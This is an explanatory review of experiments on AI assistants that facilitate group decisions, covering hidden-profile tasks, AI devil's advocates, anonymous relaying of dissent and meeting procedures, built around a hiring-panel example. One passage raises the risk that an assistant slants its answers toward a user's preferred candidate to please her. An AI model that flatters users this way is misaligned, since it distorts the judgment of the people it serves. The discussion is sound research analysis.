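The software checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 considered three possible replies: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate argument for another candidate. It scored each from 0 to 100 for how useful it would be at that moment. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that reply in fewer than 75 words. The devil's advocate reply scored higher when members had agreed quickly without objections, and lower when they were already disagreeing.

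The assistants were told which subjects appeared on people's private sheets, but not how any candidate had been rated. A private assistant might be told, for example, that its user had ratings for mentorship and teaching. It was instructed to focus on those subjects when it argued the other side, so the same message could challenge an early consensus and remind the user that she had something to add.

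The next table shows the decisions separately from the information behind them. The split-vote numbers follow from the odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report. In the last row, a member had grounds to prefer the best candidate if that candidate led on the facts she had read or seen in the chat.

| Result in 46 groups | No assistant | Private assistants | Shared assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
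| Private facts mentioned about the best candidate, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| All three voted for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three voted for the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Votes split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| At least two members had grounds to prefer the best candidate | 18 | 13 | 23 |

Much of the improvement came with more frequent unanimous agreement. Without assistants, 15 of the 23 unanimous groups were right, or 65%. Private assistants raised the number of unanimous groups to 37. If 65% of those had been right, 24 would have succeeded, only two fewer than the 26 that Córdova and colleagues observed. The same calculation for the shared assistant gives 25. Members of both kinds of assisted group also wrote about 60% more messages agreeing with a choice.

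Groups with private assistants produced 14 more unanimous votes than unaided groups, with 11 more right answers and three more wrong ones. The assistants therefore seem to have done more than push people into agreement, because if groups had simply settled on one of the three candidates at random, only about a third of the additional votes would have been right.

But a two-to-one vote for the best candidate counted as a failure, so the split votes may include some successes. If 11 of the 23 split groups without assistants voted that way, the groups without assistants would also have had 26 successes under a majority rule. Some of the apparent gain could then come from persuading a last holdout to join a majority that was already right.

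The last row also makes it hard to attribute the success of groups with private assistants to better information. Fewer of these groups than unaided groups had at least two members with grounds to prefer the best candidate, yet more of them chose that candidate. When at least two members had such grounds, 11 of 13 groups with private assistants were right, compared with 9 of 18 unaided groups. When one member or none did, 15 of 33 groups with private assistants were right, compared with 6 of 28 unaided groups. In each of those 15 successful groups, at least two people voted for a candidate whom the facts they had seen did not clearly favour. They may have sensibly trusted a colleague who had better evidence, or been lucky.

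The evidence for better information sharing is stronger for the shared assistant. Groups that used it mentioned significantly more private facts about the best candidate than unaided groups did, and in half of the groups that used it, at least two members had grounds to prefer that candidate. Participants also rated it more favourably than the private assistants on seven of eight measures. Some people with a private assistant complained that it gave each member different messages.

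### Why the results differ

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two experiments. With private and shared assistants combined, Córdova and colleagues' results are compatible with a gain of roughly 7 to 41 percentage points. The low end of that range is just above the largest gain compatible with Alsobay and colleagues' results.

The most important difference is probably which options the members' information favoured at the start. In Alsobay and colleagues' task, all five sheets favoured the same wrong city. In Córdova and colleagues' task, each member's sheet favoured a different candidate, so one person in every group began with evidence for the right one and there was no majority to overcome. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that starting preferences can make a large difference even without a facilitator. In their study, 7% of groups succeeded when everyone began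 with the same wrong preference, compared with 62% when members disagreed and one was right.

An assistant that helps people reach agreement is useful to a group stuck between three candidates, but much less useful to a group whose members already agree on the wrong one. About 90% of the groups choosing a city were unanimous, compared with half of Córdova and colleagues' unaided groups, so help with reaching agreement could hardly have improved the city groups' results.

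This explanation could still hold even though the unaided groups' success rates were almost equal, at 31% and 33%. Alsobay and colleagues counted the decision that most members reported, while Córdova and colleagues required a unanimous vote, so the second task may have been easier but scored more strictly.

The second task also had a simple rule for finding the answer, which was that the best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings. Participants had to pass a test on this rule before starting. The assistants' summaries counted those ratings, so a group could find the answer by comparing the counts. The people choosing a city had no such rule for weighing friendly residents against bad traffic. The hiring panel faces the same difficulty, as it has to decide how much one rescued project matters.

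A clear rule may not be enough if members know what the others prefer. Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and other researchers found that majority members were more biased towards their own preference than minority members were when judging private facts. A task with a demonstrable answer reduced the bias, but only when members had not been told one another's preferences.

The incentives differed too. Córdova and colleagues paid each participant a $1.50 bonus if all three group members chose the best candidate, which gave a lone dissenter a reason to join a majority that seemed right. Alsobay and colleagues paid everyone a flat $3.75.

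The assistants may also explain some of the difference. GPT-5 is a newer model than GPT-4o, and it intervened when an intervention seemed necessary instead of every 90 seconds. It could also argue against an emerging consensus, which might help people reconsider the facts they already have. Just over half of the people with private assistants received at least one of these counterarguments, as did about three quarters of those with a shared assistant. Because every assistant could use all three kinds of reply, the experiment cannot show how much the counterarguments contributed.

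Testing Córdova and colleagues' assistant on Alsobay and colleagues' task would settle much of this. Until someone runs that test, the more encouraging result applies best to groups that already disagree. The hiring panel falls between the two experiments, with four members who favour B and one who has good reason to favour A. If the fifth member underrates her fact and also favours B, the panel is closer to the groups whose members all preferred Myloria.

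### Writing facts down before asking anyone

Groups can also change their procedure, with or without an AI. This may do little, since hidden profiles have remained difficult for groups despite many attempts to improve their performance, as Nicholson (2019) notes in a doctoral thesis. But the procedures affect different parts of the process, so some may help where a facilitator does not.

One procedure is for each member to write down what she knows and thinks before she consults an assistant or hears from her colleagues. This would make an assistant's influence easier to notice. In the earlier calculation, one assurance from an assistant raised a member's confidence in B from 75% to 90%. If she had written down 75%, she could ask which new fact justified the increase. If none did, she could return to 75%, which would leave her more open to the fifth member's fact.

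A written record also preserves details that an assistant might edit out. A member who writes "I saw A take over a failing project" before asking for help can check whether the assistant's polished version still includes that detail.

Writing facts down is not enough to correct a group that starts with the wrong preference. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had participants copy out every fact word for word, rate how strongly it counted for or against the candidate, and then spend another ten minutes memorising the facts before stating a preference. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate still nearly always failed to choose the right one.

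Recording a choice can also do harm, as it did in a small experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues when people had to choose after reading only one list of facts. The panel's members might therefore do better to write down their facts and a rough probability, keep both private, and choose later. A probability may be easier to revise than a declared favourite, but the experiment did not test this.

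### Naming who knows what

Colleagues cannot easily ask about a fact that only one person knows, because they do not know it exists. Asking is easier when they know which subjects each member is likely to know about. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, tested this by telling groups which member had extra information on which subject. These groups mentioned more of the clues that only one person held and chose correctly more often.

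Naming an expert might help by giving her a duty to speak on her subject and giving her colleagues a reason to believe an unfamiliar fact that nobody else can confirm. Baumann and Bonner (2013) report in *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?* that groups discuss information more thoroughly and weight it more appropriately when all members know who is expert in what.

On the hiring panel, the chair could begin by asking who has worked with either candidate, which is more specific than asking whether anyone has something to add. The fifth member can answer without contradicting anyone. Even if she thinks her fact is trivial, she only has to say that she once worked with A.

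The benefit of assigning experts depends on members wanting the same thing. Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues (2013) gave three-person groups a hidden profile, assigned experts in some of them, and varied whether members had cooperative or competitive goals. Assigning experts helped groups share private information when members were cooperating but hindered sharing when they were competing, possibly because a member who knows she is the only source on a subject also knows that nobody can expose what she leaves out. If two panel members are each trying to get a friend appointed, labelling them as the experts on their friends could lead them to share less.

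### Keeping preferences back

The panel could also agree that nobody will say whom they prefer until everyone has listed what they know. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's experiments on hearing others' preferences support this rule.

People who learned their colleagues' preferences paid less attention to the facts and did worse. The experiments ruled out two other explanations for the worse performance, that people dug in to defend their own position or that they had more information to handle. Asking members to keep an open mind would therefore not address the problem, whereas delaying the announcement of preferences prevents it.

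Learning the others' preferences did harm even when one of them favoured the right option, and this second detail matters more to the fifth member. If she opens by saying that she supports A, her colleagues learn that the panel is divided but may take in less of what she says next.

This is compatible with the evidence that disagreement helps groups, because members can disagree without opening the meeting with their disagreement. Members who disagree have a reason to go through the facts at length, and they may do so better if they start with the facts and discover the disagreement along the way.

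The rule is easy to adopt but hard to follow, because people reveal their preferences through the facts they choose and how enthusiastically they present them. The other panel members may also know the head of department's view from earlier conversations. A chair could ask each person for one point for and one point against each candidate, which makes preferences harder to detect and brings out faults in the favourite.

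### Joining the discussion one at a time

Rogelberg, Barnes-Farrell and Lowe (1992), in *The Stepladder Technique*, proposed a stricter procedure in which members join the group one by one. For a group of four, it works as follows:

1. Everyone thinks about the problem alone.
2. Two members discuss it.
3. A third joins, presents her ideas before hearing theirs, and then discusses the problem with them.
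4. The fourth does the same, and only then can the group make its decision.

Each person who joins the discussion has to give her own view before she hears the group's. A hiring panel could have the head of department join last, so that the others discuss the candidates before they hear which one the head prefers.

Early results favoured the stepladder technique. Groups ranked 12 items by how useful they would be after a plane crash in winter, and the researchers compared each group's ranking with that of its best member working alone. In the 1992 experiment, 56% of stepladder groups beat their best member, compared with 13% of ordinary groups. Rogelberg and O'Connor (1998), in *Extending the Stepladder Technique*, let 26 stepladder groups set their own pace and compared them with 26 ordinary groups. This time 62% of stepladder groups beat their best member, compared with 23% of ordinary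 groups, and the best members of stepladder groups had more influence on the result than those of ordinary groups.

The stepladder groups took about 26 minutes in total, though, while ordinary groups took about 12. The comparison is a fair test of the whole procedure, because ordinary groups could have talked for longer. But it cannot show whether the order of entry helped or whether the stepladder groups just benefited from a longer discussion.

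*Using the stepladder technique to improve team performance* (1995) also found that the technique led to better decisions, in a study of 40 groups of management students ranking equipment for a moon landing. But *Does the Stepladder Technique improve group decision making?* (Winquist and Franz, 2008) reported a series of failed replications, so the technique has weaker support than the early figures suggest.

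Whether the technique draws out private facts is also uncertain. Everyone in the survival exercises read the same description, so the groups gained by recognising the best judgment among their members. A member who presents her ideas first may well mention a fact that only she knows, but she may leave it out if she thinks it unimportant. The medium could also matter. Foster and Coovert (1997) tested the technique with 80 four-person teams and found that teams working face to face differed fundamentally from those communicating by computer, so an employer that builds the procedure into chat software should test it there.

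### What a private assistant could do

A private assistant could apply each of these procedures before the meeting, while the fifth member can still think in private. It could begin by asking what she knows that is not in the file, how she knows it and how sure she is, and save her answers before giving its own view. This would keep a record of her judgment and make it harder for the assistant to replace that judgment with its own.

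The assistant could also ask her not to say which candidate she prefers, so that it cannot slant its answers towards that candidate to please her. Notes from earlier conversations might still reveal her preference. When helping her prepare what to say, the assistant could put her facts first and her conclusion last.

To help colleagues learn who knows what, the assistant could offer to tell the chair that she has worked with A, without saying what happened. The chair could then invite her to speak about A. Some participants disliked it when Alsobay and colleagues' AI called on them in public, so the assistant should ask her permission first.

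The stepladder is harder to apply privately because it requires the whole group to cooperate. If the panel discusses the candidates in writing, each assistant could help its user post her own assessment before the software reveals the others'. In a meeting room, an assistant could only help her prepare an opening statement and remind her not to ask the others for their views beforehand.

These uses assume that the assistant will prioritise getting information from the user over pleasing her, and an ordinary assistant may need explicit instructions to do this. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, private assistants with such instructions did not significantly increase the number of private facts that groups mentioned about the best candidate. But their nudges reached only 22% of participants and gave only general encouragement to discuss overlooked subjects. A direct question about what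 only the user knows might work better.

### Keeping a member's confidence

The assistant could tell the panel the fifth member's fact directly instead of relying on her courage to raise it. But she may have told the assistant about the project because she thought nobody else would see the conversation, and if assistants pass on what they hear, people will tell them less.

On the earlier figures, an assistant that keeps what she says private but asks a good question could raise the chance that the panel hears her fact from 30% to 51%. An assistant that automatically passes on whatever she tells it does better only if the chance of her telling the assistant is still more than 30%. That chance may be 30% or less if she knows that her head of department will read the message.

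Removing her name would do little to protect her. If she is the only panel member who worked on the project with A, everyone will know where the information came from. An anonymous message also prevents colleagues from asking her what A did, and without those details they cannot judge how much the episode matters.

Other people may also have a stake in whether the information is shared. A panel member might know that a candidate has been ill, or have heard something from a former employer who asked her not to repeat it. Such facts are private in the ordinary sense as well as in the sense used in hidden profile research, and the panel may have no right to consider them. An assistant set to disclose every unshared fact would often reveal them. Any assistant should show the user the exact message and its recipients, and send nothing until she agrees.

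Confidential information can also leak through an assistant's questions. Suppose one system serves all five members and learns about the rescued project from the fifth. If it asks the other four whether they know anything about A's past projects, they may guess that someone told it something. Even telling the fifth member that nobody else has mentioned the project would reveal something about her colleagues' private conversations.

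Córdova and colleagues' design avoids most of these problems. Each private assistant could see the group's chat and which subjects its user had information about, but not the information itself or what other assistants had told their users. An assistant for the hiring panel could similarly compare what the fifth member tells it with the shared file and nothing else. It could then point out that the file does not mention the project, explain why her colleagues might want to know about it, and leave her to decide whether to tell them.

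## AI-written objections and relayed dissent

If an assistant leaves the fifth member to decide whether to speak up, she may still say nothing. An AI could instead make its own case against B, or pass on her objection anonymously. Researchers have tried both, with mixed results.

### Challenging a machine or a majority

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI objector in groups that already had advice from another AI. The 350 participants, in 120 groups mostly of three, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw one from a statistical model called RiskComp, and discussed the case by text before the group decided by majority. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp without data on Black defendants with few previous offences. In the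 experiment, it was right about only 37.5% of those defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others.

A devil's advocate built on GPT-3.5 joined the discussion in 96 of the groups. It challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's initial view. In some groups it posted three short criticisms at the start, and in others it kept replying to people as they talked.

Only the version of the advocate that kept challenging RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly five to seven percentage points. It only just reached statistical significance, which is weak evidence when four versions were tested. Most of the gain came from the kinds of defendants that RiskComp had been trained on. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp's wrong predictions.

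Challenging the majority had no reliable effect on accuracy. Only 17 groups had the AI advocate that challenged the majority throughout the discussion, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the AI's arguments may have been unconvincing, or that its challenges may have made people less confident and less willing to talk. The advocate also had no new facts to offer, because it had read the same profile of the defendant as everyone else. An AI that has read only the hiring panel's file would have the same limitation.

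People in the most accurate groups thought they had done worst. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 among people without an advocate. Similarly, groups with contrarian AI teammates felt less safe but did better on the survival task. Constant objection can also put people off good advice. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI playing devil's advocate made people less likely to rely on AI both when it was wrong and when it was right.

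### Three seniors and a junior

Chiang and colleagues studied groups of equals, whereas *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* reports an experiment with 96 Koreans in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups spent 20 minutes discussing by text whom to promote to team leader and another 20 discussing which contractor to hire. Neither decision had a correct answer, and each had a safe option, a riskier one with more potential and an unattractive compromise. The seniors' instructions stressed the company's stability, while the junior's stressed the need to make an impression with a bold choice.

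The researchers told juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation of them. After the discussions, the seniors met to decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, although everyone received the same amount.

Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In the AI discussion, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In half the groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The researchers intended the AI's own posts to hide the relayed ones, and they did not tell the seniors that the AI could relay messages. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, an earlier paper describing the system, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) expected it to make people in the minority feel safer.

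The table gives juniors' average ratings on seven-point scales and the amount they wrote to the group and the AI:

| Juniors' results | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

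AI-written counterarguments made juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied, but did not reliably change their psychological safety. Relaying dissent made all three of their ratings worse. Seniors' ratings hardly varied.

A shorter report on the same experiment, *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, states that relaying increased participation, but the full results are less clear. Juniors sent about the same number of messages in all three conditions. They typed more when they could use the relay, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

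Interviews suggest why relaying backfired. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Seniors could dismiss a relayed message without knowing it came from a colleague, but the junior who sent it knew whose view was being dismissed. One junior had expected the AI's backing to win more recognition for their opinion, and felt intimidated when it didn't. Juniors also had to follow the discussion while deciding what to tell the AI, then wait up to eight messages for the AI to post.

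Decisions followed the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, whatever help the junior had. This is not necessarily a failure, because the seniors were three of the four members and their case was at least as strong as the junior's. But juniors became more satisfied without any clear increase in their influence.

Each AI condition had only 12 juniors. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, tested counterarguments alone. It had 12 groups, and the juniors' average psychological safety with the AI was the same 4.08, with an identical spread. The two papers therefore seem to share these groups, so the second is probably not independent support.

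If they do, the earlier paper allows a fairer comparison. Juniors in the counterargument groups averaged 3.67 without AI, so their psychological safety rose slightly with it. Since all 24 juniors averaged 4.25 without AI, those in the relay groups would have averaged about 4.83, and they fell to 3.17 with it. The fall was therefore probably larger than the table suggests, though some of it may have been chance if those juniors' first ratings were unusually high.

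### Whether anyone has to hold the objection

In Nemeth's experiments, the same words had more effect when they came from a sincere dissenter than from someone assigned to object. Relaying dissent through an AI loses this advantage, because the seniors read the junior's sincere view as the routine output of a program designed to disagree.

Some seniors also noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's consensus, which made it less credible. Any program that opposes whatever the group currently favours will shift in the same way. Moscovici found that minorities gain influence by being consistent, but a junior who steadily supported one contractor would have had her arguments mixed with whatever other arguments the AI produced.

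Doubts about the source matter even more when the message makes a factual claim. In the earlier example with invented figures, the four panel members who favour B give A a 25% chance of being the better candidate before they hear about the rescued project, and an 80% chance if they believe the story. If an AI tells the story as its own and they think it has a one in three chance of being true, they give A a 43% chance (⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 25%) and stay with B. They would switch to A only if they thought the story had more than about a 45% chance of being true.

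An AI's objections might still help by encouraging someone else to disagree. A single ally greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments, even when the ally was wrong, so an AI may not need to be convincing to be useful. One junior in Lee and colleagues' experiment said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." An AI can also raise a difficult point without making it personal. A participant in *Are We On Track?* (2025), a study of AI prompts in meetings, said the AI had made the group reconsider something "without anyone feeling attacked".

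So far, the evidence that AI objections make dissent easier is about how juniors felt, not what they did. Juniors wrote no more when the AI argued against the seniors, and decisions did not clearly change. But the juniors may not have been holding much back, since without AI they sent about as many messages as the seniors. They were also anonymous and talking to strangers, and the bonus at stake in the earlier paper was only 5,000 won, a few US dollars. An employee facing her own head of department might hold back more, so AI objections might help her more.

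It is also unclear whether people would count an AI as an ally. In a 1990 experiment described in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), 58% of people's public answers conformed when the majority belonged to their own group, but only 8% when it consisted of outsiders. A group that regards an AI as an outsider may ignore its objections too. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), earlier studies disagree about whether artificial agents exert social pressure, although robots seem to exert more when they look or behave more like people.

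One advantage of a language model over a person assigned to object is that it can write a full case for either candidate on request. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people often argue superficially for positions they do not believe.

### Anonymity, credit and accountability

Seniors might have paid more attention to relayed messages if they had known that some came from a person. *Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) tested a relay in which everyone knew that the messages came from group members. Sixteen students in four groups wore headsets that showed a virtual character called Bob sitting at the table. To have Bob speak, a member privately chose whether he should question, challenge, agree or suggest, then picked a topic and one of three proposed points. Bob raised his hand and made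 the point at the next pause, without naming the member.

Each group held one discussion with Bob and one with an anonymous text board. Half of the 16 students said they had used Bob for something they did not say aloud, and three said the same of the board. This difference could be due to chance. Bob spoke 13 times, on behalf of only five people. Four of these remarks drew related replies within 20 seconds, and three of the four led to longer exchanges. After a remark about drinking water, for example, four people began working out how much the group would need. None of the six posts on the board had a similar effect.

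This suggests that groups can take relayed points seriously, though possibly not because they knew a person was behind them. A character who speaks aloud is harder to overlook than a line of text. These groups also had no senior members.

Telling a group that messages may be relayed also makes it harder to hide who sent one. Each of the Korean groups had only one junior, so the seniors could probably have guessed where a relayed objection came from if they had known about the system. The students in Shen and colleagues' study were equals, and 13 of the 14 who were asked had not worked out whom Bob was speaking for, while the other had guessed from who was silent. A relay therefore protects people best when several members might have made the objection, which is not true of the fifth member's story about A.

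Anonymity can also deprive a dissenter of credit for being right. One student in Shen and colleagues' study worried that if an idea was good, "someone else might take credit for it". In a workplace, if nobody knows that the fifth member prevented a bad appointment, her colleagues may have no more reason to listen to her next time. She can still feel a rejection personally, as another student did when the others dismissed what Bob had said on the student's behalf.

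Relaying objections anonymously also weakens accountability. A junior in the Korean experiment asked, if the AI's words changed the decision, "is that my responsibility or its responsibility?" An anonymous sender can make a careless accusation without having to defend it, and can also make one opinion look like two. In one of Shen and colleagues' groups, a student said aloud that Candidate C looked ideal and then had Bob agree. The student may have meant no harm, but a member of the hiring panel who favours B could do the same to make the majority seem larger. Limiting each person's use of the relay would reduce this problem, though it could also silence someone with several good objections.

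The sender may also not recognise her own point after the AI rewords it. Bob once expanded a student's remark into a longer claim that the student considered only partly right, and a Korean junior found the AI's version too formal. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* recommends letting senders edit and approve the text and choose when to post it. This would give them back some control but add work during the meeting.

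### Arguing, relaying or helping someone speak

A third possibility is for the AI to help the fifth member prepare, then leave her to speak for herself. The three designs differ in what they can tell the panel and in how well researchers have tested them:

| Design | What the panel could learn | Who could answer questions | Evidence from groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI argues | Neglected points in the file | The AI, but only from the file | Juniors were more satisfied, but decisions did not clearly change |
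| The AI relays | The fifth member's fact, if she confides it | The fifth member, if the system lets her send follow-ups | Juniors felt less safe with a hidden relay; groups took up some points from an open one |
| The AI helps her prepare | The fifth member's fact, in her own words | The fifth member | No direct test with a lone dissenter facing superiors |

Bob's system would have trouble relaying the fifth member's fact. It uses what the group has already discussed to generate the points that users choose from, so it is unlikely to offer her a fact that nobody has mentioned. One student complained that refreshing the list kept producing similar options. A relay for private information should let people write their own messages.

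Helping her prepare would keep a visible person behind the objection, which Nemeth's results support. An assistant could help her set out what she knows and play a sceptical head of department while she practises. Córdova and colleagues tested private assistants that did something related, building counterarguments around subjects on the user's own sheet. But the assistants were told not to mention which information was private, so they could not point out that a user's colleagues might not know it.

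Similar tools exist, but mostly for managers. *Conversation Coach* (Wu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that lets managers rehearse difficult conversations aloud with simulated employees. *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* (2025) studied managers' views of a comparable tool and noted that researchers knew little about how well such training works. A tool for the fifth member would have to simulate the manager instead.

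Some evidence suggests that practice with an AI changes how people talk. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people who received feedback from an AI coach improved on the same aspects of empathic conversation that the feedback covered. The study included workplace conversations. But comforting a colleague is very different from contradicting a superior, which people may be afraid to do even when they know what to say.

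Preparation also leaves the dissenter with all the risk. If the head of department punishes people who disagree, a well-rehearsed objection may only make the fifth member easier to single out. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* suggests that relaying dissent might still be worthwhile where open dissent could bring severe punishment. In an ordinary workplace, helping her speak seems the better first choice, because she keeps the credit and her colleagues can question her. This judgment rests on indirect evidence, since nobody has compared the three designs in the same experiment.

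The designs can also work together. One of Shen and colleagues' students had Bob raise a point, saw the group take it up, and then joined the discussion in person. The fifth member could similarly have an AI ask whether anyone has worked with either candidate, then tell her story in reply. Participants in design sessions for *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) liked the idea of private prompts from a meeting assistant, so the AI could also privately remind her to speak then.

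### Keeping objections from becoming background noise

People have good reason to stop listening to an AI that objects to everything. When Chiang and colleagues' AI devil's advocate repeated itself, one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." A senior in the Korean experiment at first found the AI useful for prompting thought but increasingly ignored it as the discussion went on.

An AI's objections could be more informative if it objected less often. If it objects to every choice, its objection is no evidence that a particular choice is wrong. If it instead objects to 60% of wrong choices and 15% of right ones, an objection is four times as likely when the group is wrong, which is enough to lower a member's confidence in B from 75% to 43%. Establishing these rates would require a record of past decisions, which few hiring panels could supply.

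Even a discriminating AI would probably not object to B, because the file it has read favours B. But it could ask what the file leaves out. The Korean researchers recommend short questions about missing considerations, posted when a group converges quickly, repeats its agreement without new evidence or is about to vote. For the hiring panel, a suitable question would be "What do you know about either candidate that is not in the file?"

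The group also has to respond to the question. The same researchers suggest requiring a short reply from every member, asking people to update their ratings after each AI message, or making the group complete a checklist before it votes, but they did not test any of these. A required reply could easily become a formality, with members typing "nothing to add" just to get to the vote. It would probably work better if members answered privately before seeing one another's replies, and if the chair had to read out any new fact, with the sender's permission, before the group voted.
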